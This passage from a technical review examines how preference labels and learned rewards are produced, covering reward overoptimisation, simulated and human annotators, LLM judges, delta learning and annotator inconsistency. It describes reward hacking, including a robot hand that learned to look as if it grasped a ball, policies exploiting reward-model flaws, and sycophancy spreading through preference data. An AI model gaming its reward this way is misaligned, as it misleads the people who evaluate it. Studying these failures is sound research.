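Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit erodes. The Best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain reaches its maximum of 1.25 when N is about 1,400.

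Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives rather than deriving them. But they chose the Best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimisation could go further before doing harm.

In these experiments r* existed and the labels contained no noise or disagreement, yet too much optimisation still made the policy worse. Random error in the learned reward isn't enough to explain this. Suppose the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Any increase in the learned reward would then come half from the noise and half from the gold reward, so the gold reward would keep rising.

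Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the hidden reward mainly to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. An optimised policy then writes answers far longer than any in those pairs, at lengths where the rule no longer holds.

Noiseless labels don't determine the scale of the learned rewards, so Gao and colleagues set it using the gold model's preference probabilities on a separate set of pairs. A developer with human labels doesn't have these probabilities.

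### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

More labels made the learned rewards better, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

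The argument treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and has four steps.

1. The best of n draws improves slowly with n. On average it lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For large n, this grows like √(2 log n).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. The gain is therefore at most about √(2 log M) standard deviations.
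3. Choosing the best of N draws uses up about log N of the KL budget. A budget of K therefore pays for the best of about e^K draws, which gives a gain of about √(2K).
4. Both limits apply, so the smaller one decides.

Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses once achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the formula's upper limit. This uses M comparisons and reveals the full ranking, and the logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of M. If the labels have Bradley-Terry noise, ranking the responses by their number of wins works almost as well, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

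The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. When labels are the limiting factor, raising the gain by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 separate pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. They fitted a straight line relating that peak to √log M.

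With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks (R²). For the smallest reward model, R² was 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M and log M are almost linear functions of each other, so they are hard to distinguish with these data. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger reward models, but not for the smallest. Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of the labels but lowered R² only to about 95% or 96%.

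These results support the shape of the curve better than the explanation for it. In the theorem, labels are informative only about the responses they compare, but in the experiment labellers had compared none of the responses used for evaluation, so the whole gain came from the network's ability to generalise. The researchers also increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of labels.

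The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. In the proof, the learned reward is the expected gold reward given the labels. The two have the same average under every policy, so optimising the learned reward further can't lower the average gold reward, but this isn't guaranteed when the learned reward comes from a trained network.

### Adding noise to simulated annotators

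A perfect oracle is an unrealistic annotator, so several simulators add errors. Sun and colleagues sample labels from the logistic formula, which makes mistakes most common when two responses have similar scores. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from a perfect oracle for robot tasks and changes one thing at a time. Its simulated teachers include one with Bradley-Terry noise, one that reverses 10% of its answers, one that labels similar clips as ties and one that skips pairs in which neither clip is good.

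Wrong labels often severely hurt the two algorithms tested. Ties and skipped pairs did not, and on a difficult walking task they sometimes led to better policies than the perfect oracle's labels did. Ties may have helped because a forced choice pushes the rewards of two nearly equal clips apart, whereas a tie pulls them together.

For language models, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* by prompting existing models such as GPT-4. A single GPT-4 prompt was far too consistent. Its labels differed from the majority of its other answers about 10% of the time, while a human's label differed from the majority of other humans' about 35% of the time. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts. This pool agreed with the majority vote of three humans 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. For training,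 they also reversed 25% of the labels at random.

The noise changed which methods looked best. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, Best-of-N kept improving up to N = 1,024 and appeared much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, performance peaked and then declined, and reinforcement learning performed better than Best-of-N. The noisy pool reproduced the peak and decline. Random reversals caused most of this over-optimisation, since the 13 annotators without them showed none.

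However, Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tested that produced over-optimisation. The resemblance to the human curves is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weak evidence that human inconsistency consists of random reversals. Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation with perfect labels, so noise is not necessary for it. They used smaller reward models and much larger values of N, which may explain why their results differ from those of Dubois and colleagues.

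Randomly reversing labels does not change how the responses rank, but the labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model, because no response can beat another more than 75% of the time, however large the reward gap.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the Bradley-Terry form exactly. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and sampled each simulated label according to the probability implied by the model's scores. Two labels sampled for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average.

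With labels this noisy, it matters which pairs a developer chooses to have labelled. For one pair, the simulator favoured the first response 57.5% of the time. A perfect oracle would have identified the better response with one label, but after 40,000 queries across many prompts, one of the learners still ranked the two in the wrong order. Double Thompson sampling ranked them correctly. It maintains ten reward models whose predictions differ where evidence is thin, picks two at random, and requests a comparison between the responses that each scores highest. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000.

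That saving may not hold for human annotators. This simulator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Heckel and colleagues showed that algorithms that rely on the model to choose their comparisons can fail when the data depart from it slightly.

### What a fixed function leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it captures the mismatch between the learned reward and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. This kind of error can't occur with a gold reward model, because its score defines success.

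AlpacaFarm provides a direct check, because Dubois and colleagues also had people judge policies trained on simulated labels. The simulator ranked 11 systems in nearly the same order as the human pipeline did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But its estimate of how much a particular policy had improved was badly wrong. According to the simulated annotators, reinforcement learning on the noisy pool's labels raised the win rate against a reference model from 37% to 47%. Human judges saw no improvement:

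| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human crowdworkers | 55% |

The single GPT-4 prompt imitated human annotators less well, but training on its labels produced a better policy. Realistic noise in the labels helps predict how methods will compare, but it makes the trained model worse.

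Results can also depend on the choice of gold model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used an LLM judge with 32 billion parameters as its gold model. This judge compares two stories directly, so r* may not exist. It agreed with 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes. The study trained smaller judges on the gold judge's labels, then used them to train policies. In seven of eight settings, judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings than judges that reasoned first, although the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set.

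When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two of these settings, the policies trained by immediate-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, so the advantage was no longer clear. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its highest gold rating opened with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot penalise this repetition, but a human annotator who has read the line fifty times might well start choosing the other story. That annotator's labels would depend on what they had read before, which a function of the prompt and response cannot represent.

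High agreement between a gold model and human labels doesn't rule out such effects. The reward model behind the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues matched about 75% of held-out human labels. If two simulated labels for the same pair agree 62% of the time, the reward model can match at most about 74.5% of the simulated labels. The two figures come from different sets of responses, so the comparison is rough, but people agreed with the reward model about as often as Bradley-Terry labels sampled from its scores would. Agreement would also be 75% if the remaining quarter of the labels came from annotators who consistently valued something else. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the randomness as differences between raters, since one person would rarely contradict themselves on the same question. But their simulator draws every label independently, so it doesn't capture preferences that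 a rater applies to every pair, such as a dislike of long answers.

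## Records of how working pipelines make labels

A simulation generates labels from a chosen reward function r*, but developers of real models have no such function to start from. They hire people or prompt models to produce labels, discard some of them and train on the rest. If a latent reward underlies the remaining labels, each of these steps has helped shape it.

There is little public information about these steps. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from feedback, Lambert calls preference data "the most opaque part of the modern post-training pipeline". A developer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders normally don't see, and contracts often restrict the developer from releasing the data. He describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while still settling its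 goals and methods. OpenAI published the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, but later deleted them. Lambert hosts a copy he recovered. Developers also choose which pipelines to describe, so the documented ones may be more careful than the rest.

### Human annotators and their instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed these instructions could prefer a useful answer containing a false claim over a less useful but entirely true one during training, then reverse that preference during evaluation, without changing their mind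 about either answer. The latent reward function r* behind these labels therefore reflects OpenAI's order of priorities.

Anthropic's paper on its helpful-and-harmless data, from the same year, says crowdworkers were largely left to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The prompts and the people differed from OpenAI's, so the difference between the two papers' agreement rates does not measure the effect of looser instructions.

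The answer format also affects r*. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale and no middle option, so annotators had to prefer one response, while some other interfaces allow ties. Most developers then keep only which response won, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT labellers to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training.

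The way a pipeline records ties can change the fitted reward gap even when the labellers' opinions stay the same. Suppose labellers compare A with B 100 times, preferring A 42 times, preferring B 18 times and calling it a tie 40 times. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 70% of the remaining comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.85. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, A gets 62% and the gap is 0.49. If the form has no tie option, the gap depends on how labellers choose when they see no difference.

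Merging votes also changes the fitted reward gap. If each annotator independently picks A 70% of the time and the developer keeps only the majority vote of five, A wins 84% of the merged labels. The gap rises from 0.85 to 1.64, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline for labelling pairs to train a family of reward models. It tells annotators much more about what to prefer. Before a person judges a pair, language models write down the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, which qualities the user wants and a guideline for judging that pair. The annotator applies the guideline and can correct it. Annotators must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code. They may consult language models on other matters but may not leave the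 decision to them.

Liu and colleagues tested how much these aids matter by training reward models on pairs that people had checked in three ways. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of reward-model benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 with pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when the checkers also had the written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they used the full protocol and its tools. Most of the gain came from the rules and tools rather than from human judgment alone. This shows that the rules bring labels closer to those in the benchmarks, but not that they bring them closer to what the annotators would have preferred without the rules.

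The paper acknowledges that people in most annotation projects state their own preferences, whereas its annotators apply criteria set in advance. This makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. The team also gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any pair where an annotator could not choose between the responses. One example in the paper is a vague question to which both responses ask for clarification in slightly different words. The fitted reward will still rank such responses, as with the video clips that people could not compare.

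### Labels from a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the annotator with an LLM judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a standard version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*:

1. The developer writes a prompt containing instructions, sometimes worked examples, the user's request and two responses numbered 1 and 2.
2. The developer reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word, and rescales them to add up to 1.
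3. The developer swaps the two responses and repeats the process, because judges tend to favour one position.
4. The average of the two probabilities for a response becomes its label.
5. A reward model learns to reproduce these averages.

If a judge gives A a probability of 90% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, averaging the two gives a label of 70% for A and a fitted reward gap of 0.85. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but it also distorts the gap. A judge with a true reward gap of 1.10 and a bonus of 1.10 for the first position would give these same two probabilities. If the true gap between B and C is also 1.10, the averaged labels imply gaps of 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C, and 1.79 for A over C. Bradley-Terry requires the first two gaps to add up to the third, which would make it 1.69. The discrepancy is small, but averaged labels can therefore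 violate the model even when the judge follows it in each order.

A 70% win rate among people comes from their making different choices, while a 70% label from an LLM judge comes from one calculation that gives the same result each time the developer repeats it with the same prompt. The reward function is fitted to both in the same way, so with an LLM judge the reward gap measures how confident the judge is.

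Developers can adjust a judge's confidence. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the judge compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and Anthropic got better results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so no label could imply a larger gap, even if one response was harmless and the other gave instructions for a crime.

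In other pipelines, the judge scores responses against a rubric. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) summarises the one used for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. Several strong models respond to each of 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the responses, at a total cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring response is labelled the winner and a lower-scoring one the loser. According to the Tülu 3 report, GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the score is the average of the four ratings, so they all count equally.

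Like labels from a fixed reward model, these labels exactly fit the noiseless form of the hidden-reward assumption, with GPT-4o's average score as r*. They would fit it even if GPT-4o had assigned the scores at random.

The choice of pairs matters too. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, describes updating this pipeline with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the responses. The new data was no better than the old dataset and sometimes made the trained model worse. The developers suspected that most of the responses were now good, which left little contrast between winner and loser. They fixed the problem by including responses from weaker models in every set and taking the worst response as the loser, instead of any lower-scoring one. But the labels now mostly compare good responses with bad ones, so the reward has to be extrapolated to differences among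 good responses, which matter most once the policy has improved.

*Olmo 3* uses no preference labels in its later reinforcement-learning stage. For open-ended chat, an LLM judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and that score is the reward. Here r* is the judge's score, so there is no latent function to infer.

### Humans, LLM judges and reward models together

Skywork-Reward-V2 combines all three kinds of labeller. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets, most with synthetic prompts or responses, and kept 26 million after checking them in two stages.

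The first stage covers about a million pairs in eight rounds. People label some pairs under the protocol described above, producing the "gold" labels, and language models label others. The team trains a reward model on the language models' labels and tests it on the gold ones. When the reward model gets a pair wrong, the pipeline fetches up to eight similar pairs for labelling, but it fetches only one when the model is correct with 90% confidence. When language models label a new pair, their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled. Each model votes several times, and the pipeline merges the votes first within each model and then across models.

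The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. If the best reward model so far gives an existing label a probability above 50%, the label stays. Otherwise, the language models label the pair. A pair then passes a further filter if its original label agrees with a "gold" reward model, trained only on the human-verified labels, and with either the language models or the best reward model. In an experimental version, the team also reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained on those pairs. This raised the average benchmark score of its largest model from 85.8 to 88.6.

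To compare ways of labelling, the team relabelled the gold pairs by several methods:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Humans without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are rates of agreement with the pipeline's own gold labels, not accuracies in the usual sense. People made the gold labels with the help of language models and under detailed guidelines, and the best-performing method draws its examples from the same collection. The method therefore unsurprisingly reproduces those labels better than people working without the tools. On subjective pairs, which may have no correct answer, 84% measures how well the method follows the pipeline's labeling conventions.

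In a separate, more independent check, people judged a random sample of second-stage pairs. They agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%. The pipeline seems to remove many labels that people would call wrong.

It also removes cycles. Suppose the original labels prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the gold reward model scores the three responses 3, 2 and 1. The label preferring C to A contradicts these scores, so the filter drops it or the team reverses it. If the scores had ranked C first and B last, the label preferring B to C would have been dropped or reversed instead. Pairs that the language models relabelled against the reward model could still form a cycle.

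Liu and colleagues say this is deliberate. They accept that human preferences are often intransitive, and write that the pipeline corrects or "down-weights" labels whose cycles contradict the gold reward model. The steps they describe keep, relabel, reverse or drop pairs, but don't assign them weights. They also suggest that others could use the same data to train models that allow cycles, but the filter would already have removed much of the cyclic preference data that those models are designed to represent.

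Such a pipeline enforces the consistency that the theory assumes. If a Bradley-Terry reward fits the final dataset well, that is partly because an earlier one helped select it. A test for cycles in people's preferences would have to use the labels from before filtering.

What r* refers to depends on which of the three labellers has the final say:

| Labeller | Source of the label | Source of error | What r* denotes |
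|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | A person's choice under written instructions | Misreading, lack of expertise, lapses of attention, unclear instructions | How well a response meets the instructions, as this group of people understands them |
| Reward model | The higher of two computed scores | Mistakes in its own training labels, poor extrapolation to unfamiliar responses | The reward model's score, exactly |
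| LLM judge | The probability of a verdict, or a comparison of rubric scores | Sensitivity to order and wording, gaps in knowledge | The rubric score if there is one, otherwise a summary of how this model responds to this judging prompt |

### Labels that nobody judges

In some pipelines, the label depends only on how the developer produced the two responses, and no person or model compares them. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. The developer samples one response with the lowercase instruction and another without it, and labels the first as better. A few lines of code can check that the first response is all lowercase.

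Delta learning applies this idea to quality in general. Geng and colleagues took the winner of each pair from a small model and the loser from an even smaller one in the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs by DPO. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, made with much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave 63.0.

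The smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, so some of these labels are wrong. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so changing almost a fifth of the labels made little difference. This suggests that training relied mainly on the overall difference between the two models, and much less on which response was better in each pair.

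*Olmo 3* uses the same recipe with a wider gap between the two models, preferring answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. According to the report, too few open models were available to supply the varied responses that a judge-based pipeline would need for its reasoning models. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter version, training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, but a score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. For the non-reasoning models, the developers combined delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and found that the two complemented each other.

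The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues on independently drawn winners and losers implies that a reward fitted to delta-learning pairs measures how much more likely the stronger model is than the weaker one to write a given response. This includes differences in reasoning skill, but also every other habit that distinguishes the two models. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. If the two answers are drawn independently and only one has bullet points, that answer is the winner 90% of the time.

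A network has to learn this from features that recur across prompts, and formatting recurs more reliably than a correct step in a particular proof. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well one such feature predicts the label. If a share p of the winners has the feature and a share q of the losers, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

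1/2 + |p − q|/2

when ties are broken by a coin flip. For the bullet points this gives 75%. Adding more data from the same two models doesn't reduce the figure, because the difference in their habits stays the same.

When Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters supplied the winning responses and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion the losing ones, the winner was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and an LLM judge. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but one of these pairs could still be told apart by style. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and hash marks ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so 100% of the time.

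Filtering can add further differences. *Olmo 3* removes preferred answers that mention another company's model, among other things, but leaves the rejected answers unfiltered because its developers think a bad rejected answer may provide a useful contrast. Any such mention left in the data is therefore in a rejected answer, and a fitted reward will penalise it heavily. The developers probably want this penalty, but it comes from a rule about branding and need not reflect the preferences of either of the two Qwen models. For chat, the developers also limit the difference in length between winner and loser to 100 tokens (word fragments). This weakens length as a signal but does not remove it, because the winner can still be the longer response in most of the remaining pairs.

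Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the winner had three sections with bold headings and the loser had two. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 of these sections per response to 81.1, and it turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three sections, the average barely changed. No training pair included a response with more than three sections, so the preference for 81 came entirely from extrapolation.

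Curci and colleagues argue that shortcuts of this kind make delta learning worse than judged data. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on datasets with the same prompts but different responses. The original dataset, which used many source models and an LLM judge, raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Several models trained on single-pair data also learned to tell winning responses from losing ones much more accurately, without a matching improvement on the benchmarks.

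This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data using a single pair of models. The two studies trained different models on different prompts, and either difference might explain the conflict. The newer study also does not prove that style caused the shortfall, because its datasets differed in their responses as well as their labels, and the researchers did not retrain with the stylistic differences removed. As an indirect test, they drew responses from nine models, ranked the models in three tiers by benchmark scores, and labelled the response from the higher tier as better. Three of the four models they trained on this data improved more than they had with responses from a single pair of models. The average gain for one of them, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four still did worse than with the judged dataset.

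Habits that matter more than formatting may spread the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference data unrelated to agreement. Its experiments include delta-learning pairs.

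## Studies of human annotators

If a person's labels come from a latent reward, that person should usually give the same answer when asked the same question again. Most preference datasets can't be used to test this, because each annotator sees a pair only once, under one set of instructions. Some researchers therefore look for cases where one person judged the same thing twice. These cases show how stable the answers are, but not why they change. Other researchers change one factor, such as the wording of the question, and compare the resulting labels. This can show that a factor affects labels, but not how much it matters in ordinary annotation work.

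### Repeated ratings of the same text

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see, and they received no guidelines on what makes a reply good. The second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts.

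Ghafouri and colleagues found near-duplicate prompts by comparing their embeddings and keeping pairs above a similarity threshold. They set the threshold lower for PluriHarms because no annotator in that dataset had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs |
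|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

Some annotators gave the same reply very different scores. One PRISM annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to argue that an answer can mean four different things.

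A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey sharply changes the distribution of answers.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995. For example, people react differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

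A measurement artefact comes from the task, for instance when an annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values and should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording, although some are only partly formed.

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt:

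| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but half-formed | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

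The table shows the researchers' interpretations of these cases more than the annotators' thinking. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine a reasonable preference about the text, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries went in that category. They classified the neutral answer about Kanye West as a constructed preference because a reader could see it as either balanced or evasive, but nobody asked the annotator which they had in mind. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores.

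They also selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so an annotator who gave the same greeting 80 twice could not have entered the sample. The 57% figure therefore does not estimate the share of non-attitudes among all PRISM ratings, or even among ratings of greetings.

### What the inconsistency counts include

The counts of 136 and 240 include many differences that a perfectly consistent person could produce. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs have identical prompts, but only 65 have identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different texts, and one may have been better.

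The PRISM total is also uncertain. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent instead of 20%. They don't explain the discrepancy. The 55% figure fits better with the average score difference they report, 23.7 points. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining 20% would have to differ by about 59 points on average, whereas the 44 identical cases differ by 35. But the larger set probably contains many pairs of different replies to the same prompt, because PRISM shows people several replies at once.

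PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. According to their appendix, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 observations. The 240 include these observations, even though the ratings are sensible.

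A stricter count includes only differences of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts and of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. By this count, 78 of the 673 observations (12%) were inconsistent. On the equivalent prompts, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Another doubt is that the PRISM interface can show an annotator two identical replies at once. Up to four models answer a person's opening message, and after that the person rates two replies from the model they scored highest. One annotator thanked a model for its advice, then gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which told the annotator they were welcome and mentioned the model's tips on investing. Such a specific exchange is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations, so the annotator probably saw both copies on one screen. If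 so, the different scores would not be evidence of how opinions change over time.

Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, an annotator could give that score by not moving it. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that rating responses on a scale is more demanding than choosing between them and adds noise to each person's ratings.

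Even when someone's ratings really change, their preferences may not. For example, an annotator might score two replies 40 and 60 on Monday, then 70 and 90 on Friday because they are in a better mood. Both scores rose by 30 points, so both count as inconsistent, but the annotator prefers the second reply on both days and would give the same preference label. PluriHarms is further removed from preference labels because its participants judged how harmful a request was and never compared two responses.

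The study is good evidence that some people give very different scores to the same text. It does not show how often annotators reverse their pairwise choices, which a developer fitting a Bradley-Terry reward would need to know.

Measuring that rate would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project that spends $5,000 on 10,000 annotations would pay another $250 for 500 repeats.

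### Whether unstable answers lean one way

One could argue that developers can reasonably train on unstable choices, because random utility models were designed for them. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, for example, Bradley-Terry represents this as a reward gap of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when annotators construct their preferences by weighing legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next. But they object that the model does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording or order of the options.

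Annotators who have no preference distort the fitted reward less when they answer at random than when they share a habit, such as choosing the longer response. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and choose it nine times out of ten, while the other 40% answer at random. A wins 74% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still ranks first. If the 60% instead choose A only six times out of ten, and the other 40% choose B eight times out of ten because it is longer, A wins just 44% of the comparisons. The fitted reward then ranks B first, although the annotators who have a preference favour A.

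The disagreement therefore depends on whether unstable answers lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that they do. The researchers compared how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a type of harm, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that annotator's ratings. Annotators with below-median relative variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

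Their appendix gives a smaller effect than the reported figure. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reach a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, so removing the less consistent half flips 11% of verdicts. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differ from panels drawn from everyone on 11 prompts. The reported figure appears to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7%. The comparison has no control with annotators split at random, so it isn't clear how many verdicts would flip just because the panels are small.

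A more serious problem is that this measure of inconsistency doesn't involve asking anyone the same thing twice. Someone who scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous will look less consistent than someone who gives all five a 95. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could produce a link between consistency and severity even if everyone's judgments were stable.

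The three equivalent pairs are more direct evidence. Both versions in one pair ask for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The version about overriding boron controls and "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6 for harm, while the version about manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. One person scored the first version 100 and the second 0. The wording seems to have shifted ratings in one direction here, unless people thought "ignoring alarms" showed a worse intention.

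The averages for the other two pairs differed by no more than 1.1 points. In the pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences almost completely cancelled out, as a random utility model would predict. Only one of the three pairs showed a lean, so the evidence for a general lean is weak.

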